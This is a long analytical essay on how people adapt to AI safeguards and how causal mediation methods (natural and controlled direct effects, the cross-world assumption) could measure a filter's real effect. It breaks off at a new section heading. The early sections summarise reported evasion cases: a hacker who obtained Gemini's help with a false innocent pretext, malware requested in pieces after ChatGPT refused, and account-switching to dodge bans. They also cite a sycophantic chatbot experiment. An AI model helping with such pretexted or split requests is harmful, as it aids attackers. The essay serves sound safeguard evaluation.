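A chatbot's logs can't show where people go after they leave, but researchers can ask them. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. One user was angry when ChatGPT refused to continue but later decided it had been right to recommend getting help. Another understood the refusal but still felt that "nobody could help me". A third switched to Google's Gemini, which could at least offer some guidance.

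None of these people was trying to do harm, and six interviews are too few to show how common each reaction is. They do show that a first reaction may not last. In the survey, users and professionals rated the psychological impact of refusals in a set of scenarios from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Ratings averaged 3.49 for the short term and 4.07 for the long term. A study that looks only at the user's next message would miss any such change.

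The best evidence on people who intend harm comes from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert online campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead despite the refusal. These status reports also described the use of other AI models, especially Chinese ones, running on the group's own computers.

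The refusal worked if we count harmful outputs from ChatGPT, because the model did not write the plan. It may still have prevented little harm in the world, although the campaign might have been better planned with ChatGPT's help. OpenAI learned of the outcome only because the user came back with a different task. Someone who moved all their work to another system would have left nothing for OpenAI to find, so companies' reports probably miss many cases of displacement.

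Some people who misuse an AI system respond to a refusal by rewording their request and continuing to use the system. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a hacker who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into. Gemini declined on safety grounds, but gave useful help once the hacker claimed an innocent purpose. According to Google, the hacker used the same pretext for several kinds of attack over several weeks, until the company disabled the accounts and other resources involved. Because the refusal had changed how the hacker phrased many later requests, someone who evaluated only those requests would find that the filter rarely triggered, and might wrongly conclude that there was little misuse to stop.

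MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports that Russian-speaking users asked for malicious software piece by piece after ChatGPT blocked direct requests. If the pieces were less useful than a complete answer, or took longer to assemble, the safeguard still reduced harm somewhat.

Bans can fail in the same way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that returned to ChatGPT and used it to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found people misusing AI by creating accounts automatically and switching between them to use the best models anonymously.

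People who switch accounts or use several models may not be responding to bans. Google notes that people also switch accounts to get around usage limits and exploit free trials, and they might use several models because each is good at something different. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in scientific publishing, counts a change of tactics as evasion only if it responds to a control. By that standard, the hacker who reworded a request after Gemini refused it was clearly evading a control, but people who use several models may not be.

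We also can't tell from these reports how often misusers give up, because companies write about the people they catch, and someone who stops after one refusal gives them little to report. The reports show that some determined people reword their requests, come back or move elsewhere. But none of the reports compares misusers who faced a safeguard with similar misusers who didn't, so we can't isolate the safeguard's effect.

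### Avoiding legitimate topics

A safeguard can also discourage people with harmless questions. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), some women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health worried that the system might flag their conversations as criminal, depending on where they lived or which words they used. One said that "certain prompts are like maybe red flags". Others weren't worried, and one described herself as "just a normal human being" asking about her health.

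Refusals can create the same worry. One user Tang and colleagues interviewed was chatting about how alcohol affects people as they age when the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice. He wondered what it would do with what he had told it, because it no longer seemed to be on his side. A psychologist in the same study saw a parallel with her own clients, who sometimes say they will tell her nothing more after she has had to call the police.

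The interviewees' worries don't show that they changed their behaviour, and all of them were still using chatbots. To measure avoidance, researchers would have to compare what people ask when they believe a system is monitoring them with what similar people ask when they don't. Neither interview study made this comparison. A study of chatbot users would also miss people who had stopped using chatbots altogether.

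Deterring harmless requests doesn't change the amount of misuse, but it can distort how we measure it. Suppose people send 1,000 requests a day and 10 are harmful. If fear of monitoring deters 200 harmless requests, the harmful share rises from 1% to 1.25%, and it looks as if the safeguard made users more likely to misuse the system. Counting harmful requests instead of their share avoids this mistake, but it doesn't measure what people lost by not making those 200 requests.

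### Relying on the system to catch problems

The driving research suggested that people who rely on a safeguard might become less careful. The best data on whether this happens with AI come from coding agents, which are AI systems that run commands on a user's computer. The harm in these cases usually comes from the agent's own mistakes, so the data apply to misuse only by analogy.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each action by default. Users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Most requests are for routine actions, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers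 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's experiment is strong evidence that people stop reading the requests, but the likely reason is habit or fatigue. The experiment can't show whether trust in a safeguard makes people careless, because Anthropic did not vary whether testers believed an automatic check would catch what they missed. The testers were also not risking their own work, which may have made them less careful than usual.

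People also loosen these controls in ordinary use. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off the permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them. Some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. We can't say how much automatic approval raises the risk without knowing how many people use it without trouble.

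Users who approve an AI agent's actions less carefully don't always supervise it less. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from checking each action in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. It's also possible that people who like to check everything stopped using the product, so the remaining users were more trusting even though no one's behavior changed. No safeguard differed between the groups, so the comparison doesn't isolate a safeguard's effect.

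A warning might have the opposite effect and make people more careful. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested this with 2,800 people who discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. For some people, the banner above the chat warned that the chatbot was sycophantic. Nothing else differed between the groups, so the design isolates the effect of a message on users. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. However, the study concerned flattery, and the banner didn't block anything.

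Developers can also change their behaviour without checking code any better. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites eye-tracking research in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

If people relax, the effect depends on how much they were catching before. Anthropic now offers an automatic check called auto mode, which blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in its experiment. People refused only six that auto mode would have let through. If people kept checking as before, adding auto mode would raise the number of commands caught from 143 to 943, a gain of 800. If they stopped checking completely, auto mode would still catch 937, a gain of 794. In the notation used for road safety, f would be about −0.01, meaning that relaxing would lose almost none of the benefit.

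Users could lose more by giving the agent riskier work or letting it do more. Anthropic says that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though these customers may already have differed from others. The testers missed 910 dangerous commands and auto mode missed 116. If those rates held in real use, users would have to expose themselves to nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before auto mode left them worse off.

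## What is the natural direct effect, and how does it differ from other effects?

Evans's formula for road safety compares a safety measure's actual effect with the effect it would have had if people had behaved as before. We can't directly observe this second effect, because people who notice a safeguard may already have changed what they do. Statisticians have defined it, mostly for use in medicine, but they found that "unchanged behaviour" can mean several things and that the meaning chosen can change the answer a great deal.

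### Where the idea comes from

Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, trace the idea to Robins's work as a doctor who regularly testified about whether chemicals at work had probably caused someone's illness or death. Statistics courses didn't cover this question, so he set out to answer it himself. At the time, direct effects had formal definitions only in linear models, where each cause adds a fixed amount to the outcome regardless of the other causes. In 1986 Robins gave a more general definition, which compares the outcome with and without a cause while holding another variable at one chosen value for everyone. Statisticians now call this the controlled direct effect.

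Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, studied how to separate a cause's direct effect from the part that passes through an intermediate variable. Their "pure direct effect" is the effect the cause would have if that variable were held at the value each person would have had without the cause. Richardson and Rotnitzky illustrate this with a trial in which quitting smoking reduces both heart attacks and high blood pressure. The pure direct effect is the change in heart attacks if people quit but each person's blood pressure stayed what it would have been had they kept smoking.

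Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) adopted this definition and renamed the effect the natural direct effect. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug causes headaches, and some patients take aspirin for them, which may change how well the drug works. A manufacturer that wants to know whether the drug would still work if it stopped causing headaches needs the natural direct effect, which is the drug's effect when each patient takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin alongside the drug needs controlled direct effects, which are the drug's effects at particular doses of aspirin.

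The natural direct effect can be zero even when the controlled direct effect is not. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect for this patient is zero because the patient would not take aspirin without the drug, but the controlled direct effect with aspirin is not zero. Similarly, a detector that recognises only disguised requests would have no natural direct effect on a system whose users have never had a reason to disguise their requests, even if it worked perfectly on disguised ones.

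Pearl also describes a firm considering whether to hide a decision from a competitor. The natural direct effect is what the decision would achieve if the competitor did not react to it. Of Pearl's examples, this is the closest to a chatbot filter, because people who want to misuse a chatbot also react to what they know about its defences.

### The vaccine example

In 2026 Gonçalves and colleagues proposed using the natural direct effect to study vaccines and the behaviour that follows vaccination. They illustrated it with invented numbers in which vaccination leads more people to have many social contacts.

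| | Many contacts | Few contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of disease, unvaccinated | 35% | 25% |
| Risk of disease, vaccinated | 21% | 14% |
| Share of people, if unvaccinated | 30% | 70% |
| Share of people, if vaccinated | 70% | 30% |

Without the vaccine, the overall risk is 0.30 × 35% + 0.70 × 25% = 28%. With the vaccine and people free to change their behaviour, it is 0.70 × 21% + 0.30 × 14% = 18.9%. Effectiveness, the proportional fall in risk, is therefore 32.5%. If vaccinated people kept their old behaviour, the risk would be 0.30 × 21% + 0.70 × 14% = 16.1%, and effectiveness would be 42.5%.

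The vaccine cuts the risk by 40% for people with many contacts and by 44% for people with few, but by only 32.5% overall, partly because vaccinated people meet more people. Someone who saw only the overall figure might conclude that the vaccine gave weak protection.

Gonçalves and colleagues think that natural direct effects will sometimes suit vaccine policy better than controlled direct effects. A health authority could encourage people not to change their habits after vaccination, but it could hardly make everyone have the same number of contacts. Even if such a campaign worked, people's contacts would still vary for other reasons, such as their jobs. The natural direct effect keeps that variation, so it estimates how effective the vaccine would be if the campaign fully succeeded.

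### The same effects for a safeguard

None of these works discusses AI safeguards, but their definitions carry over to the safeguard A, user behaviour B and misuse outcome Y.

| Effect | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Total | E[Y(1, B(1))] − E[Y(0, B(0))] | The change in misuse when users are free to adapt |
| Natural direct | E[Y(1, B(0))] − E[Y(0, B(0))] | The change if each user behaved as they would have without the safeguard |
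| Natural indirect | E[Y(1, B(1))] − E[Y(1, B(0))] | The change that users' adaptation causes while the safeguard is active |
| Controlled direct | E[Y(1, b)] − E[Y(0, b)] | The change if every user behaved in the same way, b |

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, because E[Y(1, B(0))] appears in both and cancels. Each way users can behave has its own controlled direct effect.

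The term Y(1, B(0)) is strange because it combines an active safeguard with the way users would behave without one. Naimi (2014) reviews a long technical dispute over how to interpret such combinations. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) points out that the natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if someone can explain how to bring the combination about. The obvious way to do this with a safeguard is to hide it, though users who get poor answers may still change their behaviour in response.

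### A filter that people learn to evade

Suppose every user in a group wants the same kind of harmful help from a chatbot and tries once. Let the outcome Y be 1 if the chatbot gives the help and 0 if it doesn't. Let B be 1 if the user disguises the request and 0 if they ask plainly. All the figures are invented.

| | Plain request | Disguised request |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, no filter | 0.50 | 0.40 |
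| Chance of success, with filter | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Share of users, no filter | 90% | 10% |
| Share of users, with filter | 40% | 60% |

Disguising a request slightly lowers its chance of success when there is no filter, perhaps because the chatbot is more likely to misunderstand it. Assume for now that the chance of success depends only on the filter and the wording, and is the same for every user. Average misuse is then

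- 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.49 without the filter
- 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.20 with the filter
- 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.075 with the filter but unchanged behaviour.

The total effect is 0.20 − 0.49 = −0.29. The natural direct effect is 0.075 − 0.49 = −0.415, and the natural indirect effect is 0.20 − 0.075 = +0.125. In the vaccine researchers' terms, the filter is 59% effective when users can adapt and 85% effective when their behaviour is unchanged. In Evans's notation, f is about −0.30, so adaptation cancels about 30% of the direct benefit.

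The controlled direct effect is 0.05 − 0.50 = −0.45 if everyone asks plainly and 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 if everyone disguises the request. A company that tested its filter only on plain requests would see a much larger effect than one that tested it only on disguised requests. A block rate on a fixed set of test prompts also depends on which prompts the testers chose.

Pearl shows that, in simple cases like this one, the natural direct effect is an average of the controlled effects, weighted by how people behave without the cause. Here that gives 0.9 × (−0.45) + 0.1 × (−0.10) = −0.415. The same filter could therefore have a different natural direct effect in another group of users. If half of that group disguised their requests before the filter arrived, perhaps because they had learned to do so under an older filter, the effect would be only −0.275.

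A filter's natural direct effect can depend heavily on how people phrase their requests, so an estimate from one product may not hold for another. This complicates one of Pearl's arguments for caring about direct effects, which is that they should hold more widely than total effects. For example, a birth-control pill may cause blood clots directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which themselves cause clots. The pill's total effect therefore depends on how likely women are to become pregnant, while its direct effect reflects biology. The filter's controlled effects for plain and disguised requests are more likely to carry over to another product, provided that people disguise their requests equally well in both.

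Richardson and Rotnitzky describe another definition that Robins considered in 1986, which covers only people whose behaviour the cause would not change. If the filter makes nobody stop disguising their requests, 40% of users ask plainly either way and 10% disguise their requests either way. This definition leaves out the other half, who switch from plain to disguised requests, even though they are the reason for separating the pathways.

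Robins also pointed out that such effects can contradict each other when a cause has more than two levels. A weak filter might reduce misuse compared with no filter, and a strong filter might reduce it compared with the weak one, yet the strong filter might increase misuse compared with no filter. This is possible because each comparison covers a different set of users.

### Why the order matters

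The natural indirect effect of +0.125 seems to show that users' adaptation increases misuse. But we can also ask what the same change in behaviour would do with the filter switched off. Average misuse would then be

E[Y(0, B(1))] = 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.44.

This gives four averages.

| | Behaviour as without the filter | Behaviour as with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter off | 0.49 | 0.44 |
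| Filter on | 0.075 | 0.20 |

Launching the filter moves misuse from the top left of this table to the bottom right, and we can split that change into two steps in either order. If we add the filter first, misuse falls by 0.415, then rises by 0.125 when behaviour changes. If behaviour changes first, misuse falls by 0.05, then by another 0.24 when we add the filter. The total is −0.29 either way, but the behaviour change increases misuse in the first order and reduces it in the second.

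The indirect effect of +0.125 follows Robins and Greenland's definition, and the one of −0.05 follows Pearl's. In Pearl's example, his version corresponds to a firm that bluffs a competitor into believing it has made a decision. A chatbot company could similarly announce a filter and never install it. More people would then disguise their requests, making those requests slightly less likely to succeed. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, call the choice between the two decompositions "somewhat arbitrary" in many contexts.

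The answers differ because the filter and the disguise interact: the effect of one depends on the other. The filter lowers the success rate of plain requests by 0.45 but that of disguised requests by only 0.10, a difference of 0.35. It also leads an extra 50% of users to disguise their requests. Multiplying that share by the difference gives 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175, which is the gap between +0.125 and −0.05. Daniel and colleagues call this part the mediated interaction. It arises only when the filter is on and users have changed their behaviour because of it, so it could reasonably be counted as either direct or indirect.

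In a linear model with no interaction, the mediated interaction is zero and the order makes no difference. That model can't describe this filter, because lowering the success rate of disguised requests by the same 0.45 would take it from 0.40 to −0.05. People disguise requests because they expect a filter to treat disguised and plain ones differently, so we should usually expect some interaction.

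*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* cites an extreme case from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. The drug is useless without the activated proteins, so its natural direct effect is zero. The activated proteins are useless without the drug, so Pearl's indirect effect is zero too. The drug does work, though, and Robins and Greenland's indirect effect accounts for its whole benefit.

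One way to avoid choosing an order is to report the interaction separately. *Causal mediation analysis*, a recent introduction to the subject, describes a split of the total effect into four parts. For the filter, they are

−0.45 + 0.035 + 0.175 − 0.05 = −0.29.

The filter would reduce misuse by 0.45 if nobody disguised their requests. Because 10% of users disguise them even without a filter, the reduction is 0.035 smaller. The filter also leads another 50% of users to disguise their requests, which makes the reduction a further 0.175 smaller. This change in behavior also lowers misuse by 0.05, because disguised requests are less likely to succeed even without a filter. The first two numbers give the natural direct effect (−0.45 + 0.035 = −0.415), and the last two give the indirect effect (0.175 − 0.05 = +0.125).

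Reporting the direct share of an effect can also mislead. Richardson and Rotnitzky describe the ratio of the direct effect to the total effect as the fraction that does not pass through the intermediate variable. Here the ratio is 0.415 / 0.29, or 143%. It exceeds 100% because adaptation offset some of the direct effect, so it cannot be read as a share of the total effect.

Real users may retry or leave as well as disguise a request, and one response can lead to another. Daniel and colleagues show that with two intermediate variables, where one can affect the other, there are 24 ways to split the total effect into pathways. Often we don't need a full split. Gonçalves and colleagues define the effect a vaccine would have if it still changed how many people someone met but no longer changed whether they wore a mask. A company could similarly define the effect its filter would have if users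 could still leave but did not learn to disguise their requests.

### When the filter also puts people off

Adaptation can also make the total effect larger than the direct one. Suppose the chances of success are the same as before, but the filter comes with a notice that frightens people. With the filter, 50% of users now make no request, 40% ask plainly and 10% disguise the request. Average misuse is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.05, so the total effect is −0.44. The natural direct effect is still −0.415, because it is calculated from how people behave without the filter. The natural indirect effect is −0.025.

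The size of the deterrence effect also depends on the order. If the same people gave up and there were no filter, misuse would fall from 0.49 to 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.24. Deterrence would then prevent 0.25, ten times as much as with the filter in place. Once the filter stops nearly all plain requests, persuading someone not to make one prevents very little. A company needs the smaller figure to judge what the notice adds to a working filter, and the larger one if it is considering a notice instead of a filter.

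The direction of the indirect effect also depends on which outcome we count. So far Y has covered only harmful outputs from this chatbot. Suppose Y instead counts harmful help from any system, and that 40% of the people who were put off get it elsewhere and nobody else does. Misuse with the filter is then 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.25. The total effect shrinks to −0.24 and the natural indirect effect becomes +0.175, although people behave the same way as in the previous calculation.

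### Who changes their behaviour

These calculations assume that all users who word a request in the same way have the same chance of success. But people who disguise their requests even without a filter may be better at it. Suppose those 10% of users succeed 75% of the time when they disguise their requests with the filter on, and everyone else would succeed 25% of the time. The average over all users is still 0.30, as in the original example. But with the filter on and behaviour unchanged, only the more skilled users disguise their requests, so misuse would be 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.12, and the natural direct effect would be −0.37.

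If we instead picked 10% of users at random to disguise their requests, misuse would be 0.075 and the effect −0.415, as before. Statisticians often use this random version because it needs weaker assumptions. However, it keeps only the share of users who disguise their requests the same as without the filter, while the natural direct effect keeps each user's own behaviour the same. In this example, the random version would overstate the natural direct effect.

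Yu, Ge and Elwert (2024), in *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues*, show in simulations that the two kinds of effect can differ greatly, and that the indirect effects can even have opposite signs. They cite a review of 16 applied studies that used the randomized interventional version, none of which clearly distinguished the two when interpreting their results.

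Yu and colleagues also compared the two approaches using data from an American experiment that gave some families in poor neighbourhoods vouchers to help them move. They examined how much of the vouchers' effect on mental health came through neighbourhood poverty and the number of times a family moved. The total effect on a mental-health score was 0.084, but the random versions of the direct and indirect effects added up to only 0.002, so they could not account for the vouchers' actual effect. Yu and colleagues describe these estimates as purely illustrative because they did not have access to the restricted data used in earlier studies.

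## What must be true before the direct effect can be estimated?

The natural direct effects calculated so far came from invented tables that gave the chance of success for every kind of request with and without a filter. A real company may know only whether the safeguard was active for each user, what the user did and how much misuse followed. It never observes a user in the condition that the natural direct effect requires, with the safeguard active but behaviour as it would be without it. To calculate E[Y(1, B(0))] from the company's data, we have to assume that the outcomes observed for some users show what would have happened with others.

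### The assumptions

Gonçalves and colleagues set out four independence assumptions for vaccine studies, and the table applies them to a filter. Let X be what the company recorded about each user before the safeguard began, such as account age and past requests. "Given X" means among users with the same records. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", so knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other.

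| Assumption | In symbols | In words | How a filter study could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard–misuse | Y(a, b) ⊥ A, given X | Who gets the safeguard is unrelated to how much misuse they would commit | The company filters only accounts that look suspicious |
| Safeguard–behaviour | B(a) ⊥ A, given X | Who gets the safeguard is unrelated to how they would behave | The company filters free accounts first, and their users disguise more requests |
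| Behaviour–misuse | Y(a, b) ⊥ B, given A and X | Among users with the same safeguard, how they behave is unrelated to the misuse they would commit at any fixed behaviour | Malicious users disguise more requests and also do more harm with the answers |
| Cross-world | Y(1, b) ⊥ B(0), given X | How users would behave without the safeguard is unrelated to the misuse they would commit with it | People who disguise requests out of habit are better at beating the filter |

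The data must also contain the users we want to compare, a condition called positivity. Among users with each kind of record, some must have the safeguard and some must not, so 0 < P(A = 1 | X) < 1. P(B = b | A = 1, X) must also be above zero for every behaviour b that occurs without the safeguard. If a filter led every user to stop asking plainly, we could not observe how plain requests fare against it. Researchers often also require that every behaviour seen with the safeguard occur without it. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) shows that the natural direct effect does not need this second requirement, so new kinds of disguise that appear only after the filter arrives cause no difficulty.

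Finally, each behaviour label has to cover the same behaviour in both groups, which is part of what statisticians call consistency. Suppose an analyst labels every reworded request "disguised", but users who face the filter have learned to write much better disguises. The label then covers different behaviour in the two groups, so comparing their "disguised" requests is misleading.

### The mediation formula

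If all of this holds, the natural direct effect equals

Σ over x and b of (E[Y | A=1, B=b, X=x] − E[Y | A=0, B=b, X=x]) × P(B=b | A=0, X=x) × P(X=x).

This is Pearl's mediation formula. For each behaviour, it takes the difference in misuse between users with and without the safeguard. It then averages these differences, weighting each by how common the behaviour is without the safeguard. The company could observe every term in the formula.

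The formula depends on three steps. Leaving out X to keep them short, they are

E[Y(1, B(0))]
= Σ E[Y(1, b) | B(0) = b] × P(B(0) = b)
= Σ E[Y(1, b)] × P(B(0) = b)
= Σ E[Y | A=1, B=b] × P(B=b | A=0).

We first sort users by what they would do without the safeguard, which needs no assumption. We then use the cross-world assumption to replace the result for users who would choose b with the result for all users. The other assumptions let us replace potential outcomes with averages from the data.

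The formula gives the correct figure of −0.415 for the earlier filter that people learn to evade, because everyone who worded a request the same way had the same chance of success.

### What randomising leaves open

Randomly assigning the safeguard ensures that the safeguard–misuse and safeguard–behaviour assumptions hold, as Miles (2022) explains in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*. It does not ensure that the other two assumptions hold. Randomly assigning behaviour as well would ensure that the behaviour–misuse assumption holds, but then we would no longer see how the safeguard changes behaviour. A company would also struggle to do this, since it can't make a random half of its users disguise their requests.

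Malicious intent is the most obvious threat to the behaviour–misuse assumption. Suppose a company runs a perfect randomised trial with 1,000 users in each group, 200 of them malicious and 800 merely curious. Let Y be harm in the world, which curious users never cause.

| | Malicious, asking plainly | Malicious, disguising | Curious, asking plainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users without the filter | 200 | 0 | 800 |
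| Share who do harm | 50% | – | 0% |
| Users with the filter | 50 | 150 | 800 |
| Share who do harm | 20% | 40% | 0% |

The filter reduces the number of people who do harm from 100 to 70, so the total effect is −30. If the malicious users had all kept asking plainly, 20% of the 200, or 40 people, would have done harm with the filter on, so the natural direct effect is −60.

If the company doesn't know who is malicious, the mediation formula gives a different answer. Without the filter, nobody disguises a request, so the formula compares only people who ask plainly. Of these, 100 in 1,000 do harm without the filter and 10 in 850 do harm with it. The estimate is −88 per 1,000 users, which overstates the direct effect by almost half, because most malicious users stop asking plainly when the filter is in place and the formula counts their absence as part of the direct effect.

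The formula can also understate the size of the direct effect. If the malicious users all keep asking plainly but a notice deters 600 of the curious ones, then 40 of the 400 people who still ask plainly do harm. That is 10%, the same as without the filter, so the formula gives a direct effect of zero when it is still −60.

If the mediator and the outcome share a cause, comparing people with the same value of the mediator creates a non-causal link between treatment and outcome, even in a randomised trial (Gabriel, Sjölander and colleagues, 2022, *Cross-direct effects in settings with two mediators*).

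If the company knew who was malicious, it could apply the formula to each type of user separately. Among malicious users who ask plainly, harm falls from 50% to 20%, and applying that drop to all 200 gives −60. Intent therefore belongs in X, but companies can't observe it. Vaccine researchers have a similar problem with people's readiness to seek healthcare, which affects both vaccination and recorded illness. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest using stand-ins, such as how many other vaccines or diagnostic tests someone had in earlier years. A company could use past bans or refusals, though these would miss a malicious user with a new account.

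### The cross-world assumption

The cross-world assumption links B(0) to Y(1, b), which nobody can observe together in the same user. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) describes what it would take to observe the combination. An experimenter would have to record how someone behaves without the treatment, then give the same person the treatment and make them repeat that behaviour.

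Robins and Greenland proposed checking the assumption with a trial in which each person experiences both conditions and nothing carries over between them. Such trials are rarely possible, and they would be hard to run with a filter because people remember encountering it. Recorded prompts are a partial exception, since a company can run them through another version of the system without involving the user.

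The assumption can fail even when the other three hold. Suppose 1,000 people want harmful help from a chatbot. Half have practice evading filters elsewhere, and the other half are novices. Without a filter, half of all requests succeed, regardless of sender or wording. 200 of the practised users disguise their requests out of habit, and the other 800 people ask plainly. When a filter is added with a notice, 300 practised users and 300 novices disguise their requests. Plain requests now always fail, while disguised ones succeed 40% of the time for practised users and 10% for novices.

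With the filter on, a quarter of disguised requests succeed. Since 20% of users disguise their requests without the filter, the mediation formula gives 0.20 × 25% × 1,000 = 50 harmful outputs if behaviour stayed the same. But the 200 people who disguise out of habit are all practised, so more of their requests succeed and the true number is 80. The natural direct effect is therefore −420 harmful outputs, whereas the formula gives −450.

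An analyst could not detect this error from the data, because without the filter practice affects only which users disguise their requests, and with it only which users succeed. Even if an experiment assigned both the filter and the wording at random, a quarter of disguised requests would get through, the same share as in ordinary use.

Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, call such a trait a cross-world confounder. Their example is a gene that slows people's walking only if they keep their natural knees and worsens scarring only if they have knee surgery. They simulated 327,680 versions of this example. For a yes-or-no outcome, the formula was off by at most 0.04 in the versions they thought realistic, but in one of them that error was almost 70% of the effect. They admit that such confounders are hard to imagine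 in practice, and my invented filter example would be just as hard to confirm.

Statisticians disagree about whether to rely on the cross-world assumption. In Pearl's causal models, each variable depends on its causes and its own random term, and the random terms are independent of one another. These models imply the assumption when behaviour and misuse have no unmeasured common cause. Robins's models do not imply it, because they restrict only quantities that could occur together under one condition. As Robins and colleagues point out, two researchers can therefore draw the same causal diagram and disagree about whether the data determine the natural direct effect.

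Critics object that nobody can enforce the assumption or show it to be false. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) says that "no physical experiment can ensure it". Critics also argue that an effect should correspond to something a person could do, and that no well-defined action produces Y(1, B(0)). *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes the field as roughly divided into sceptics and advocates. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) still calls both the effects and the assumptions behind them controversial.

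Pearl, in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, replies that the conditions researchers usually cite are stricter than necessary. Andrews and Didelez agree that the cross-world assumption is sufficient but not necessary. For example, it would be enough if the filter's average effect on disguised requests were the same for people who would disguise them anyway as for everyone, and likewise for plain requests. This condition fails in the example above, where the filter cuts the success rate of disguised requests by 25 percentage points on average but by only 10 points for the practised users.

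Nabi and Benkeser avoid the cross-world problem in a different way, by assuming that something recorded beforehand reveals exactly what each person would do without the treatment. Their examples concern vaccination and water chlorination, but for a filter, past requests might serve as that record. If last month's requests identified the 200 habitual disguisers, the company could see that 40% of their disguised requests now succeed, which gives the correct total of 80. This works only if people would, without the filter, have kept behaving as they did last month, and if the filter never makes a habitual disguiser start asking plainly. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that their conditions are plausible in most settings.

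For misuse, users' unmeasured intent seems a more pressing problem than the philosophical dispute. It would usually also violate the assumption that nothing unmeasured affects both behaviour and misuse, which sceptics and advocates both normally rely on.

### When the safeguard changes a common cause

So far, intent and skill have been traits that users bring with them. A safeguard can also change a trait that affects both behaviour and misuse. Suppose a warning makes some users distrust the company. Distrustful users are more likely to disguise their requests and to publish any harmful material they get.

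Measuring trust does not solve this problem. Suppose that without the safeguard, 20% of users distrust the company, and only they disguise their requests. With the safeguard, 50% distrust the company, and some trusting and some distrustful users disguise their requests. Plain requests then never lead to harm, while disguised requests lead to harm 40% of the time if the user is distrustful and 10% of the time if not.

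We want to know how much harm there would be if the safeguard were active but users behaved as they would without it. The 20% of users who would be distrustful without the safeguard would disguise their requests, but the amount of harm depends on how the warning affects those same people.

- If they stay distrustful and the warning puts off another 30% of users, harm is 0.20 × 40% = 8%.
- If the warning wins them over but puts off 50% of users from among the rest, harm is 0.20 × 10% = 2%.

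Both stories fit the data, because we observe each user's level of trust under only one condition. We could not tell the stories apart even in a trial with infinitely many users. As Nguyen and colleagues explain in general terms, Y(1, B(0)) combines the trust a person has with the safeguard and the behaviour that follows from the trust they would have without it. To calculate its average, we need to know how these two levels of trust are related within the same person.

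Sometimes we can rule out one of the stories. If warnings never make a distrustful person more trusting, only the 8% figure is possible. Andrews and Didelez describe a more general assumption, that the treatment may shift everyone's level of a trait but never changes their order from lowest to highest. They knew of no applied study that had used it.

Measuring users' behavior soon after the safeguard acts may also help. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work warning that such confounders are likely unless the mediator follows soon after the treatment. Trust has less time to change before a user's next message after a block than over a month of use. But studying only the next message would miss people who slowly learn to evade the filter.

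As an alternative, Gonçalves and colleagues mention treating the confounder and the mediator together. For a safeguard, this means counting trust as part of behaviour and asking what would happen if both stayed as they would be without the safeguard. In the example, the answer is 8%, since the people who disguise their requests would also be distrustful. This question may be more useful to a company considering removing the warning. The approach still requires good data on trust, and it fails if the safeguard changes another, unmeasured common cause.

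### Drawing behaviour at random

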